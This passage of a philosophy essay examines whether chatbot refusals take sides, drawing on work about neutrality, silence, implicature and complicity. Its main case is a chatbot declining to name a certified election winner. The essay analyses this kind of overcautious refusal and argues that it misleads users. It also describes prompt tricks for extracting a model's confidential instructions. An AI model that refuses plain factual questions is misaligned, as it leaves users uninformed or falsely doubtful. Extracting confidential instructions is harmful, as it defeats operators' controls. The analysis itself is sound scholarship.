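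Sadurski's reply is probably stronger for states than for chatbots. States can rely partly on a body of law to know what to expect of a neutral country. According to *Optional but not qualified neutrality the UN Charter and humanitarian objectives*, that law applies only to states, and only in international armed conflicts. Chatbot users rely mostly on experience, advertising and any rules the company publishes.

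That creates a further problem, because the company can shape the expectations we are supposed to judge it by. If it announced that its chatbot would write persuasive essays for one party only, both parties would know what to expect and neither would be disappointed. The one-sided refusal in case C would then count as neutral, which is plainly wrong.

Raz also distinguishes narrow from comprehensive neutrality, and this distinction is more useful for deciding how much a chatbot must treat equally. Narrow neutrality covers only what the parties want because of their conflict, such as weapons. Comprehensive neutrality covers everything relevant to the conflict, so a country that keeps selling food to one side can be narrowly neutral without being comprehensively neutral. A chatbot that declines to write speeches for either candidate, but checks the spreadsheets of the only one who asks, can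 likewise be neutral only in the narrow sense.

Raz thought a state could not be narrowly neutral about how people should live, because conflicts over that question involve the whole of life. Sadurski replied that even these conflicts are usually about specific resources and protections. People who disagree about obscene literature can largely limit their dispute to the laws about it. A company could similarly limit its neutrality on abortion to what its chatbot says and writes about abortion.

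### Case A against two baselines

Whether a refusal helps or hinders anyone also depends on the baseline it is compared with. According to an argument Iwasa takes from Raz, rival baselines always lead to conflicting judgements, and there are no rational grounds for preferring one.

In case A, suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. Before asking, 480 think it should be, 420 think it should not, and 100 are undecided. The chatbot declines to give a verdict and nobody's view changes. If the baseline is what people thought before asking, the refusal has helped neither side.

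Another baseline is what people would have thought if the chatbot had given a verdict. If it would have said that abortion should be legal and persuaded 20 of the undecided, that side would have had 500 supporters, so the refusal leaves it with 20 fewer supporters than it would have had. If the chatbot would have argued the opposite just as persuasively, the refusal leaves the opponents with 20 fewer. By this baseline, a refusal favours whichever side the chatbot would have argued against, and its users cannot tell which side that is.

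This second baseline is flawed as a measure of neutrality, because the chatbot could match it only by giving its verdict, and would then have to endorse one side to count as neutral. That is a good reason to prefer the first baseline in case A, though other disputes may differ.

Past practice is another baseline, and Sadurski shows how it can mislead. Some American schools have let pupils leave early for religious instruction. Critics of strict neutrality say that making these pupils wait until the end of the school day discourages religion. Sadurski points out that pupils who take outside language classes also have to wait, and this does not discourage language learning. He suggests that the critics are judging the policy against a tradition that favoured religion. When a chatbot stops providing something, the people who miss it may likewise be comparing the refusal with a practice that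 favoured them.

The choice of baseline often rests on a judgement about what people are owed. In case B it makes sense to compare the refusal with a truthful answer, because a voter has a good claim to information on the public record and no candidate is entitled to keep the voter ignorant of it. In case A neither camp has a similar claim to the chatbot's endorsement. So people who disagree about what is fair will sometimes also disagree about what is neutral, even though fairness and neutrality are different ideas.

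### More than two parties

Iwasa argues that neutrality gets harder as the number of parties grows. Suppose a state supplies some measurable good, and one person wants −4 units of it while another wants 6. The state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is 5 units away from what each of them wants. Then a third person arrives who wants 1. If the state still supplies 1, the newcomer gets exactly what they want, while the other two are still 5 units away from what they want.

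No other amount works, because only 1 is equally far from −4 and 6. The same problem arises whenever three people want three different amounts. Only the midpoint is equally far from the first two amounts, and any third amount at that distance from the midpoint must equal one of them.

Some people would allow abortion up to a certain week, a position between a complete ban and no restrictions. A chatbot that tries to be neutral by recommending a compromise is recommending roughly what they want. Fisher and colleagues likewise argue that moderate views are political positions like any other.

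A refusal avoids this problem because it recommends nothing. Iwasa replies that a government which does as little as possible favours libertarians. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that stays out of politics favours people who want chatbots to stay out of politics. This is true, but the chatbot favours them in a dispute about chatbots, and it can still be neutral about abortion.

Approximate neutrality may be enough, and Iwasa notes that the state could come closer to it by supplying an amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000 units. The three people would then be 1,004, 994 and 999 units from what they want, so the largest distance is only about 1% greater than the smallest. But the difference between those two distances has grown from 5 units to 10. Whether this is more neutral depends on whether we compare ratios or differences, and either way everyone is badly served.

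Sources differ on whether Raz thought neutrality could be approximated. Fisher and colleagues quote him as writing that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight techniques for getting closer to it. Iwasa reports him as arguing that we can neither achieve nor approximate it. The two accounts may be compatible, since Iwasa is describing a state's neutrality between whole conceptions of a good life. A referee can be more or less neutral between two teams even if no state can come close to being neutral about how people should live.

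### Helping whichever side is wrong

Another argument for taking sides applies regardless of which party is stronger. In *Taking A Side*, published in Daily Philosophy, the philosopher John Shand considers someone who knows about a conflict but cannot tell who is right. Shand thinks it very unlikely that both sides are exactly equally right, so one is almost certainly in the wrong, and anyone who stays out aids that side by default.

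Shand concedes that someone who picks a side may pick the wrong one, but argues that choosing not to choose is also open to moral judgement. He is right about that, but it is an exaggeration to say that a person who abstains aids the side in the wrong. They supported neither side, so by the same reasoning we could say that they aided both.

Suppose we score 1 for supporting the side in the right, −1 for supporting the side in the wrong and 0 for abstaining. If the probability of picking correctly is p, picking a side scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Someone who has no idea which side is right has a p of one half, so picking a side scores 0 on average, the same as abstaining. Only evidence about which side is right can raise p, so being certain that the sides are unequal doesn't help.

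In case B, the chatbot knows who won, so p is close to 1 and declining gives up nearly all the good an answer could do. In case A, a developer who was 60% confident in the chatbot's verdict would score only 0.2 on average, and there would be a 40% chance that the chatbot supported the wrong side in every conversation.

The best-known saying against neutrality also depends on knowing who is in the wrong. Standring, in *‘The case for neutrality as academic freedom’*, quotes a remark attributed to Desmond Tutu, that if an elephant has its foot on a mouse's tail, the mouse will not appreciate your neutrality. The elephant is clearly in the wrong, so the comparison suits case B and any other dispute where the facts and the injustice are both plain. In the abortion dispute, the two sides disagree about who is being wronged.

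Humanitarian Practice Network's *Neutrality* accepts that being neutral often means legitimising the power of whoever is in control, and that aid agencies must weigh this harm against the good their assistance does. It also values neutrality as a reminder not to decide too hastily which side is right. People argue in the same way that a chatbot should stay out of the abortion dispute to keep its users' trust. This argument hardly applies to an election result, because the chatbot would be withholding information that users trust it to provide.

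### If every omission takes a side

Another difficulty for Shand's argument is that, in case A, a balanced summary or a remark about the weather fails to support the right side just as a refusal does. If all of these take a side, learning that refusals do so gives a developer no reason to replace them with anything except a verdict. Even a chatbot that gives its verdict on abortion fails to support the right side in thousands of other disputes it hasn't mentioned.

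Shand limits the charge of favouring one side to people who know about a conflict and choose not to take part. Raz says that only someone who can affect the parties' fortunes can be neutral between them. These conditions excuse someone who has never heard of the dispute, but they rarely excuse a chatbot that knows about most public controversies and has a very large audience.

If every possible reply favours a side, then favouring a side cannot be a special complaint about refusals. The charge may still be true, however widely it applies. Rachels's *Killing and Starving to Death* extends the moral equivalence of killing and letting die from hospitals to famine. This implies that many comfortable people are behaving very badly, but that implication does not refute the equivalence.

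The complaint that silence takes a side is informative when it rests on a comparison. Standring criticised the European Consortium for Political Research, a scholarly association, for not condemning Israel's actions in Gaza. The association had previously condemned the actions of Russia, Iran, Turkey and Hungary, so he could compare its silence with its own record without having to show that all silence takes a side.

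The natural comparison for a single refusal is with the other replies the chatbot could have given. In case B, naming the winner would have removed a doubt that benefits the loser. In case A, a verdict would have favoured one camp openly, so neither camp has much reason to complain about the refusal.

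## The view that a refusal makes a statement

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot who won the election for governor, and it replies that it can't discuss the subject. The voter may conclude from this reply that something is wrong with the result. If the refusal conveys this, it takes a side through what it communicates. The distinction between doing and allowing harm is then little help to the company that runs the chatbot, because misleading people is an act.

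Philosophers have mostly approached the question by studying silence in conversation. They disagree about whether a silent person conveys agreement, disagreement or nothing definite, and their arguments apply to refusals in different ways.

### Silence as agreement

Philip Pettit held that when people are free to speak, silence is itself a speech act of assent. A speech act is something a person does by communicating, such as promising, warning or agreeing.

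Sanford Goldberg thought this was too strong, as Klieber explains in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*. It is unclear what conditions of free speech are, or whether we will ever reach them. Silence also usually lacks the intention that the philosopher Paul Grice thought essential to communication. On Grice's view, a person who communicates something intends the audience to respond, partly because they recognise that intention. A parent who leaves out a vase that a child has broken, so that the other parent will see it, wants to pass on information but relies on the other parent seeing the vase. Goldberg thought silence was usually more like leaving out the vase than like telling someone what happened.

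Goldberg's own principle, from *Conversational Pressure* (2020), is that people in a conversation may presume that someone who was plainly silent about a claim did not reject it, unless they have a reason to think otherwise. They may expect one another to cooperate, and someone who rejects a claim but keeps quiet is not cooperating, because the others may form a false belief about that person's reaction and perhaps about the claim as well. In Klieber's example, Charly says that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen". Burcu knows it was "Bohemian Rhapsody" but doesn't speak up, so Charly may presume that Burcu has not rejected the claim. Goldberg also defended stronger versions, on which Charly may presume that Burcu accepts the claim and, if they are seriously exchanging information, believes it.

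The presumption fails if the exchange was never cooperative, as when a stranger on a train won't stop talking. It also fails if something else explains the silence better, for example that the hearer is in a huge crowd, the subject is trivial, or objecting would be rude or dangerous.

Goldberg's principle covers replies to claims, so it doesn't apply directly to case B, where the user only asks who won. It would apply if the user claimed that the certified result was fraudulent and asked for a letter demanding a new election. In this example, helping would convey more agreement than refusing. A chatbot that wrote the letter without comment would leave the user free to presume that it had not rejected the claim. If it replied that it never writes political letters, that presumption would be weaker, because the reply gives another reason for not commenting on the claim.

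### Silence with other causes

Lackey, in *Silence and Objecting*, attacked an earlier version of Goldberg's principle, which treated silence as a sign of acceptance. She lists common reasons for keeping quiet. People save their objections for occasions when others will listen, as parents do with teenagers. People with little power, such as prisoners talking to guards, may find that objecting harms them or achieves nothing. Some people are shy, and some cultures discourage open disagreement. Silence can also signal approval or disapproval within the same culture, and people are often tired or thinking about something else.

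Hearers usually can't tell which of these reasons applies. Lackey says she hardly knows when members of her own family are preoccupied. Goldberg can treat each reason as an exception to the presumption, but Lackey answers that exceptions should be unusual and that these reasons are part of nearly every conversation.

Goldberg replies that we accept other presumptions that have many exceptions. According to the leading view of testimony, for instance, we may believe what people tell us unless we have reason to doubt them. This shows that a presumption can have many exceptions, but not that silence means acceptance often enough to justify one. Klieber also cites research by Koudenburg and colleagues (2011) suggesting that even brief silences in a group conversation often make people feel rejected. That would be surprising if people normally took silence as agreement.

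Lackey's point about hidden reasons applies strongly to chatbots, because the user sees only the refusal and not whether it came from training, an operator's instruction, a filter or chance. A user who knows how erratic refusals can be should conclude very little from a single one.

Her point about risk needs some adjustment for a chatbot, which has no job to lose but whose company may fear lawsuits, boycotts or an angry government. A user who remembers this may attribute the refusal in case B to corporate caution and infer nothing about who won.

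But Lackey also argues that the duty to object to false claims depends on a person's social status. Objections from people with more authority are more likely to change minds, and they usually risk less by speaking. She cites a Twitter experiment in which Kevin Munger used automated accounts to rebuke people for racist harassment. People significantly reduced their use of racist slurs when the account that rebuked them appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. Lackey compares the duty to charity, where we expect more of Bill Gates than of someone on the minimum wage. By this reasoning, a company whose chatbot reaches a billion people has an unusually heavy duty to correct falsehoods, and its fear of complaints is a weaker excuse than a prisoner's fear of a guard.

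### Silence as dissent

A political activist who says nothing under interrogation is plainly not agreeing with the interrogator. Tanesini uses cases like this in *Eloquent Silences* to argue that silence can itself be a speech act, and that when people use it to communicate, it usually signals that something has gone wrong in the conversation. In 2011, students at the University of California, Davis, were clearly not showing approval when they sat motionless and silent along the path of their chancellor, who had called the police to earlier protests.

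Tanesini accepts that silence sometimes communicates assent. In support of his view, Goldberg cites committees that adopt a report unless a member objects before a deadline. Tanesini replies that silence means assent there because the committee has told its members to speak up if they object. Without that instruction, the same silence could mean something else.

Tanesini also distinguishes keeping silent from letting a claim pass and carrying on talking, which indicates that all is well. Pointedly stopping indicates that something is wrong. In an example of Grice's, a guest at a tea party calls an absent woman an old bag, and after an appalled silence someone mentions the weather. The silence conveys that the remark doesn't deserve a reply. Tanesini thinks silence can be a better response to hate speech than argument, because arguing may treat the speech as a legitimate contribution.

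One objection is that many of these silences are only evidence of what a person thinks. In Grice's example, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod wants her to know that John is dead, but she can see this for herself without considering Herod's intentions. Grice concluded that Herod shows her that John is dead without telling her so. Someone who stays silent when a friend asks "Are you still mad at me?" may likewise be showing anger without telling the friend about it.

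Tanesini answers Grice's restriction with an example from Stephen Schiffer. If you invite me to play squash and I show you my heavily bandaged leg, I have clearly communicated that I can't play, even though you can see this for yourself. This is a good reply, but it doesn't help a hearer who can't tell an angry silence from a tired one, so Lackey's difficulty remains.

Refusals can also express disapproval. When a chatbot won't write an insulting joke about an ethnic group, most users would probably take the refusal as a judgement on the joke. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to refuse a user who reveals a criminal purpose, because helping would be an "implicit endorsement" of the crime. If helping can endorse a project, declining to help can withhold that endorsement, and the user may notice.

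This is a problem for one-sided refusals like the one in case C. A user who asks for an essay against legal abortion and gets a refusal may suspect that the chatbot has put the position in the same category as the insulting joke. They may suspect this even without knowing that it would have written the opposite essay, though knowing would give them better grounds.

### Silence as implicature

Klieber tries to explain how one silence can mean yes and another no. In her main example, from the television series *Dear White People*, a student called Troy tells his strict father that he and his girlfriend are thinking of spending a long weekend in Toronto and doing some legal wine tasting. His father says nothing. When the girlfriend asks whether they are still going, Troy mumbles that they aren't.

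None of Goldberg's exceptions seems to apply, since the father could easily have spoken and the subject mattered to him. Yet his silence clearly conveyed disapproval, so silence does not always suggest acceptance, even when no exception applies.

Klieber's explanation extends Grice's account of implicature. Grice thought that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, under which they should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. He derived more specific maxims from it, including quantity (being as informative as the conversation requires) and quality (saying only what one believes and has evidence for). When someone seems to break a maxim, hearers look for an intended meaning that would make the contribution cooperative.

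On Klieber's extended definition, a person who stays silent implicates a claim if three conditions hold. First, hearers can presume that the person is cooperating. Second, the silence fits this presumption only if the person thinks the claim is true. Third, the person thinks that hearers can work this out. Troy could reason that his father heard him and would have made some polite remark if he were even slightly in favour. He could then conclude that his father disapproves and wants him to realise it. Troy need not go through these steps consciously, but he could reconstruct them if his girlfriend asked.

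Someone might object that the father was refusing to take part in the conversation, as Grice recognised that people can opt out of cooperating. Klieber answers that the conversation could easily continue from what Troy had understood, for instance with the father suggesting a local play. She accepts that a more relaxed parent's silence might mean only "noted", but she doesn't see this as a weakness, since "It's wonderful weather today" also needs context before we know whether it is ironic.

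Of these accounts, Klieber's seems the most useful for judging refusals, because it explains why the same reply can mean different things without giving silence a standard meaning. But she limits it to literal silence, in which a person says nothing. She thinks cases where someone says one thing while leaving out another need a different treatment, and a chatbot that refuses in words is one of those cases.

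### What the wording takes for granted

The wording of a refusal can mislead users even before they wonder why the system refused. Many sentences have presuppositions, which they take for granted without stating. "I can't comment on such a sensitive topic" presupposes that the topic is sensitive. A common test for a presupposition is whether it remains after reversing the sentence. "I can comment on such a sensitive topic" still presupposes that the topic is sensitive.

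In case A, this does little harm, because abortion is a sensitive topic by most standards. The wording matters more in case B. "I can't take sides in the dispute over who won" presupposes a dispute, which exists in the sense that some people deny the result, but a user could easily take the sentence to mean that the question remains unsettled. "I have no opinion on who won" is worse, because it treats a recorded fact as a matter of opinion.

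OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows that a reply that suits one question can be wrong for another. It approves a reply to a question about affirmative action in which the model denies having opinions and offers several perspectives. But when a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it rejects a reply that calls the question complex. OpenAI wants a plain answer to such questions, without "false neutrality". The election question is like the second example, even though people argue about it politically.

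Presuppositions are easier to fix than implicatures, because a developer can find them by reading the refusal. A bare "I can't help with that" presupposes almost nothing about the election, but it can still carry an implicature, which depends on what the user knows about the system's other replies.

### Case B as an inference

Suppose the chatbot in case B told the user who won the elections in three neighbouring states, but later the same day replies only "I can't help with that." Using Grice's approach, the user might reason as follows.

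1. I asked for a fact on the public record, and the reply contains less information than I needed.
2. The chatbot normally tries to be helpful, so there is probably a reason for this.
3. It named the winners in three other states, so it has no general rule against naming winners, and it probably has the information for this state too.
4. The reason must therefore have something to do with this election.
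5. A helpful and honest speaker would withhold a winner's name if it lacked good evidence about who had won.
6. Whoever designed the chatbot could expect me to notice all this, and has done nothing to correct it.
7. So the refusal conveys that the result is in doubt.

The reasoning in step 5 resembles one of Grice's examples. Someone who wants to visit a friend in France asks where the friend lives, and the person answering says only "somewhere in the south". The answer is less informative than it should be, so the person asking concludes that the other doesn't know which town. The person answering has broken the maxim of quantity to keep to the maxim of quality.

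Step 5 is also the weakest, because an honest speaker may have other reasons to hold back. The company may know who won but want to avoid complaints from the loser's supporters. A user who thinks of this explanation learns from the refusal only that the result is controversial, though one who already suspects fraud may prefer the explanation that the result is in doubt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the result is in doubt. The user also thinks the chatbot would decline to answer 90% of the time if the result were in doubt, and 30% of the time if it were sound but controversial. The probability that the result is in doubt and the chatbot declines is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and the probability that the result is sound and the chatbot declines is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. After a refusal, the chance that the result is in doubt is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.09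 + 0.27), or 25%. The refusal has more than doubled the user's doubt, although the chatbot has said nothing false.

Now suppose the user knows that the chatbot declines every question about who won an election. It would have declined whether or not this result was sound, so both percentages become 100%. The chance that the result is in doubt is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), which is still 10%. The inference fails at step 3 of the numbered reasoning because the general rule fully explains the refusal.

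The company also needs to make the rule known, perhaps in the refusal itself, because a user who has asked about only one election can't tell a general rule from a special exception. The timing of the rule may matter too. If the company adopted it the week after one candidate rejected a result, users could reasonably suspect that it was really about that result.

A rule against discussing disputed elections is less safe. Users who know about the rule can correctly infer from a refusal that somebody disputes the result. But the losing candidate can trigger the rule just by making accusations, and some users will take the refusal as support for those accusations.

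It is also unclear whether the conclusion in case B is an implicature. A chatbot that declines openly may be opting out of the conversation, at least on this subject. If so, the user can no longer assume that it is trying to be informative, and any doubts come from treating the refusal as evidence. This affects what we should call the company's conduct, but perhaps not how bad it is. In another of Grice's examples, someone leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the police will suspect the handkerchief's owner. The person who planted it hasn't told the police anything in Grice's sense, but few people would think better of that person for avoiding a direct lie.

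### Refusals that reveal a secret

Refusals can also convey things that are true. OpenAI and the businesses that use its models often give them confidential instructions, and the October 2025 Model Spec tells a model to refuse when a user tries to discover them. OpenAI says the refusal itself should not reveal anything about the instructions or confirm or deny their contents.

In the document's example, a model has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. Answering "yes" would reveal confidential information and answering "no" would be a lie, so the approved reply is that the model can't help with that.

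Refusing to say whether a word is in the model's instructions conceals the answer only if the model also refuses when the word is absent. Suppose the user asks about "tapestry", "robust" and "delve", and the model answers "no" to the first two and declines to answer about the third. The user can infer that "delve" is in the instructions. A refusal to answer about one election is informative for the same reason if the model has already answered about three others.

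OpenAI recognises that even a refusal may reveal protected information if the prompt is carefully constructed. A user might, for example, ask the model to refuse if its instructions contain "delve" and to say hello if they don't. The company concludes that the model may then have to lie. It allows lying only as a last resort, when strictly necessary to protect information that someone with authority over the model has explicitly marked as confidential, or when the user is clearly acting in bad faith.

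OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. Mowshowitz, who compared the two, found them philosophically and practically similar overall.

The passage is useful evidence because OpenAI wrote it to protect secrets and had no stake in the argument about neutrality. In it, OpenAI accepts that what a refusal conveys depends partly on the question and on the replies the model would have given otherwise. It would be hard to accept this for confidential instructions and deny it for elections. The main difference is that the "delve" refusal can lead the user to a true conclusion, whereas the refusal in case B tends to lead the user to a false one.

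The same document limits when a model may follow instructions without telling the user. If a business tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres. Giving kilometres without comment counts as misleading, even though the figure is correct.

### Whether a machine can imply anything

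Perhaps none of this applies to a chatbot, because Grice's account depends on intentions. A speaker must intend to produce an effect in the audience, intend the audience to recognise that intention, and intend the recognition to help produce the effect. Klieber's third condition likewise requires the silent person to think that hearers can work out the message. If a language model has no such thoughts or intentions, its refusal cannot implicate anything. Mitchell Green's account, which Tanesini also considers, may not help either. It doesn't require a speaker to aim at any audience, but it does require an intention to make a commitment visible.

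This objection is probably correct about implicature in the strict sense, if language models lack such intentions. But that doesn't make users wrong to draw conclusions from refusals. Goldberg denied that silence usually involves the intentions Grice had in mind, but he thought hearers were still entitled to presume something from it, because people in a cooperative conversation may rely on one another to speak up.

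A chatbot can fit into this practice without having a mind. Its company trains it to be helpful and truthful, sells it as a source of answers and designs it to converse as a person would. This invites users to rely on the ordinary habits of conversation, and the company can hardly object when they do. Similarly, if the display at a railway station shows platforms for every train but one, passengers may reasonably suspect a problem with that train, even though nobody thinks the display has intentions.

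In the railway example, we would blame the company for a misleading display even if no employee meant to mislead anyone, provided that someone should have foreseen the confusion. People may also have the intention that a chatbot lacks, as the scheming operator does in the election pair.

What a user can justifiably conclude from a refusal depends on how the system comes to refuse. If it reliably answers factual questions and makes one exception, the user has fairly good grounds for drawing a conclusion from that exception. If it often declines at random, as GPT-4.1 did with some Wikipedia articles, the grounds are weak, because a sensible user should then attribute the refusal to chance. Experiments on how observers interpret someone who declines to take a position can test whether people actually reason this way.

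### Silence as complicity

Donohue (2024), in *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, offers a way to judge such conduct without settling what anyone intended. Complicity is responsibility for one's part in someone else's wrong. Philosophers usually explain it either by a causal contribution to the wrong or by intentional participation in it. Both explanations fit a getaway driver, who intentionally helps the robber. They work less well for a board member who knows of the company's serious wrongdoing but keeps quiet, because speaking up might have changed nothing and the board member may not have intended to help the wrongdoers.

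Donohue argues that people have duties concerning one another's moral deliberation, the thinking by which they decide what to do. Someone who fails in such a duty with respect to another person's wrongdoing is complicit in it. The board member is complicit because the role carries a duty to object. The duties concerning deliberation include taking reasonable care that others don't form or confirm false beliefs because of what we say, do or leave undone. We aren't responsible for every mistake people make about us, just as we aren't responsible for every accident in our driveway, but we should prevent the mistakes we could reasonably be expected to foresee.

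The same duty is meant to explain why the getaway driver acts wrongly. By driving, she acts as though robbing the bank were permissible, and so expresses something false. She may express this even if she only wants to protect the robber from harm, because her intention doesn't determine what her conduct expresses.

The hardest objection concerns people who know that speaking would be useless. Suppose Alice is cheating on her spouse and tells her friend Bernadette. Alice already understands why this is wrong, and Bernadette knows Alice won't listen. It is unclear why Bernadette would still have a duty to say anything. Donohue replies that we are often less certain about other people's reactions than we think, and that some duties hold even when fulfilling them does no visible good. Donohue admits that this may not satisfy everyone.

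The objection is weaker against a chatbot company. Among its many users, some will almost certainly change their minds when they hear who won. The company doesn't know which ones, so it can't excuse refusing everyone by pointing to the people who would never listen.

The chatbot itself could owe anyone such a duty only if it can understand and act on moral reasons, which is disputed. The company that makes it more clearly has this duty, because the company can foresee how users will interpret a refusal, test different wordings and change the rule. If the company knows that users take the refusal in case B as a sign of fraud, and keeps the refusal even though the chatbot could easily answer truthfully, it has failed to take reasonable care over their beliefs.

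That failure amounts to complicity only if somebody else does wrong. If users are just mistaken about who won, the company has misled them, but no one else has done a wrong that it could be complicit in. If the losing candidate's supporters are threatening election officials, however, and some of them cite the chatbot's refusal, then on Donohue's account the company could be complicit in the threats, even if they would have happened anyway and the company wanted only to avoid controversy.

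The account is harder to apply to case A. Donohue considers someone who believes that eating meat is wrong but drives a friend to collect a lunch that contains it. When people disagree deeply about a moral question, it is less clear what such conduct expresses, and this may depend on whether the two friends usually discuss moral issues. The refusal in case A doesn't obviously express that abortion is permissible or that it is wrong. A duty to speak might be easier to defend if a user has talked through moral decisions with the chatbot for months, but it still wouldn't be a duty to give a verdict.

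A more general limitation is that Donohue deliberately leaves open what duties we have regarding other people's deliberation. The theory can therefore explain why a company that owed users an answer would be complicit if it refused, but it can't establish that the company owed them one. Someone who thinks chatbots should stay out of politics could accept the whole theory and still deny that duty.

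Fulfilling the duty too eagerly would also be a mistake. *The scylla and charybdis of paternalism and moral complicity* (Donohue, 2025) examines the conflict between avoiding complicity and avoiding paternalism, which is roughly interfering with people's choices for their own good. A chatbot that objected whenever a user's plans seemed immoral would reduce its maker's risk of complicity, but it would also lecture many adults who hadn't asked for moral advice. The worry about paternalism has some force in case A, where a verdict could put pressure on the user's own moral judgement. It has almost none in case B, because the user has asked who won and remains free to decide what to do with the answer.

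## The view that the rule behind refusals takes the side

When a chatbot declines to tell a user who won an election, it does so because people trained it, instructed it or attached a filter to it. Those were actions, even if the refusal itself may fairly be called an omission. Someone can therefore accept that a single refusal takes no side and still object to the rule behind it, which a company made and which applies to everyone who asks.

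### Governments and policies

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule defended a similar claim about governments in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). They supposed that each execution deters about eighteen murders, an assumption that critics strongly dispute. Opponents of the death penalty might object that a state kills when it executes someone, but only fails to prevent the murders that executions would have deterred. Sunstein and Vermeule replied that a government cannot merely omit to act, because it always has some policy on murder. It might choose prison sentences and rehabilitation, with or without executions. Choosing a policy without executions, or leaving one in place, is as much a decision as choosing to execute.

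They imagined an absolute monarch who wrote the law on homicide. When her subjects kill one another, she claims to be as free not to intervene as a private person would be. The claim is absurd, because her rules help determine how many people kill.

A developer that offers a chatbot is in a similar position, because it cannot avoid having a rule. It can train the model to name the winner of a certified election or train it to decline. If it leaves the matter alone, the model will still do one or the other when asked.

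The rule also settles a trade-off between two kinds of error. Lee makes this point about criminal trials in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*. By requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, a government decides how many guilty people it would acquit to avoid convicting one innocent person, a number the jurist William Blackstone put at ten.

A developer similarly has to weigh wrong answers against missing ones. Suppose a wrong answer is k times as bad as a missing one, and the model has a probability p of being right. If declining does one unit of harm, answering does k(1 − p) units on average, so answering is better whenever p is greater than 1 − 1/k. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a missing one, the model should answer when it is more than 90% likely to be right. In case B, it might be 99.9% likely, so declining would make sense only if a wrong answer were at least 1,000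 times as bad as a missing one, or if the company had some other reason.

Other parts of the argument do not carry over so well. Sunstein and Vermeule considered three reasons why an individual's omissions might matter less than their acts, and thought none of them excuses a government's omissions. People who injure others may show worse character than people who fail to help, a duty to help restricts liberty more than a duty not to harm, and assessing the consequences of everything people fail to do would be overwhelming.

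A company can't easily excuse itself by saying that omissions are hard to assess either, since it can test its model on thousands of questions. But the people who run a company could reasonably complain that their freedom suffers if somebody demanded that their product endorse a view on abortion, whereas officials can't make that complaint when citizens ask for protection from violence. A government also sets the legal rights of everyone in its territory, while a user who dislikes one chatbot's rule can often try another. The argument therefore shows that a company chooses its rule and should be able to justify it, but not that it owes the public everything a state does.

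The comparison with governments works best for case C. Sunstein and Vermeule imagined a state that does not punish people who murder African Americans. The pattern comes close to permission, even though each unpunished murder might look like a failure to act. The one-sided refusals in case C likewise together amount to a policy of helping one party.

### Making a rule and doing harm

Lee accepts that the distinction between acts and omissions fails for the state, but argues that most of its defenders care about a different distinction, between doing and allowing harm. A person can allow harm by acting, as in Foot's example of pulling out a plug. A company acts when it adopts a rule of declining to answer, but it may still only be allowing its users to remain uninformed.

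This is a serious limit on the argument from policies. Lee illustrates it with the federal speed limits that the US Congress repealed in 1995. One study attributed 12,545 deaths over the following decade to the repeal. If a government kills whenever its choice of policy leads to deaths, Congress killed all those people, and an absurdly low speed limit might be morally obligatory. By similar reasoning, a company would take a side by adopting almost any rule, because some other rule would almost always have been better for one of the parties.

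But Lee also doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing can excuse a state. In one example, a guard at a prison camp tells Sophie that he will free five children if she shoots a prisoner, Bruno. If the children are strangers, perhaps she must refuse. But if they are her own children, who may well die in the camp, and Bruno murdered her husband, it is much less clear that she can justify leaving them there by saying she would only be allowing their deaths. The distinction seems weaker when someone has a duty to protect the people who will suffer, and states have such a duty to their citizens. Whether the distinction can excuse a company therefore depends partly on what the company owes its users.

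Lee doesn't conclude that states must execute people. States are also obliged to respect limits on their power, such as not punishing anyone more than they deserve. A company with a billion users may likewise have reasons both to inform them and to restrain its influence over them. That it chose a rule doesn't determine which reasons should prevail.

### Being able to answer

People's responsibility for failing to do something depends on whether they could have done it, whether they knew or should have known it was needed, and whether they had a duty to do it.

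Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, discusses a case about ability, often called "Sharks", that he devised with Mark Ravizza. John sees a child struggling in the sea and believes he could easily save the child, but decides not to bother. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for deciding not to try.

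Fischer and Ravizza explained this by saying that responsibility requires a kind of control. The conduct must come from the person's own way of making decisions, which must be able to respond to reasons, and the outcome must depend suitably on how the person moves. John lacks control over the outcome because the child would have drowned even if John had jumped in.

Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, proposed the simpler requirement that a person is responsible for not doing something only if they would have been able to do it had they intended to. He tested this on a case called "Sloth", in which there are no sharks but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would have stopped him from deciding to help. John never considers helping, so the monitor does nothing. Clarke thinks John can be responsible for not saving the child, because nothing would have prevented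 the rescue if John had formed the intention. Sartorio (2003), in *The Causal and the Moral*, accepts that John is responsible for the decision he made, but sees no proof that he is responsible for failing to make the opposite one. Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, criticises all three accounts.

A chatbot that was trained before the election and can't search the web resembles John in Sharks, because it could not have named the winner whatever its intentions, if it has any. But companies may also say that a chatbot "can't" discuss elections when they have trained it not to. Sartorio's case "Planted Sharks" shows what is wrong with this excuse. In it, I carelessly released sharks into the sea yesterday, and today they prevent me from saving a drowning child. I am still responsible for not saving the child. Clarke revised his requirement so that people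 can be responsible for an omission if they are responsible for their own inability to act.

Sartorio's explanation of the case supports judging the rule rather than the refusal. She argues that responsibility for one's conduct makes one responsible for an outcome only if the conduct caused it. Staying on the beach today did not cause the child's death, since jumping in would not have saved the child, but releasing the sharks did. Similarly, the training, rather than the refusal, leaves the user without an answer, because it made the chatbot very unlikely to give one.

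She also argues that an action can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, whereas an omission can't. If somebody else would have released the sharks, the person who released them still caused the death. A company that trains its chatbot to make voters doubt an election therefore can't excuse itself by saying that a rival's chatbot would have misled the same voters. A company that fails to correct their doubts has a better excuse if the voters would have ignored the correction.

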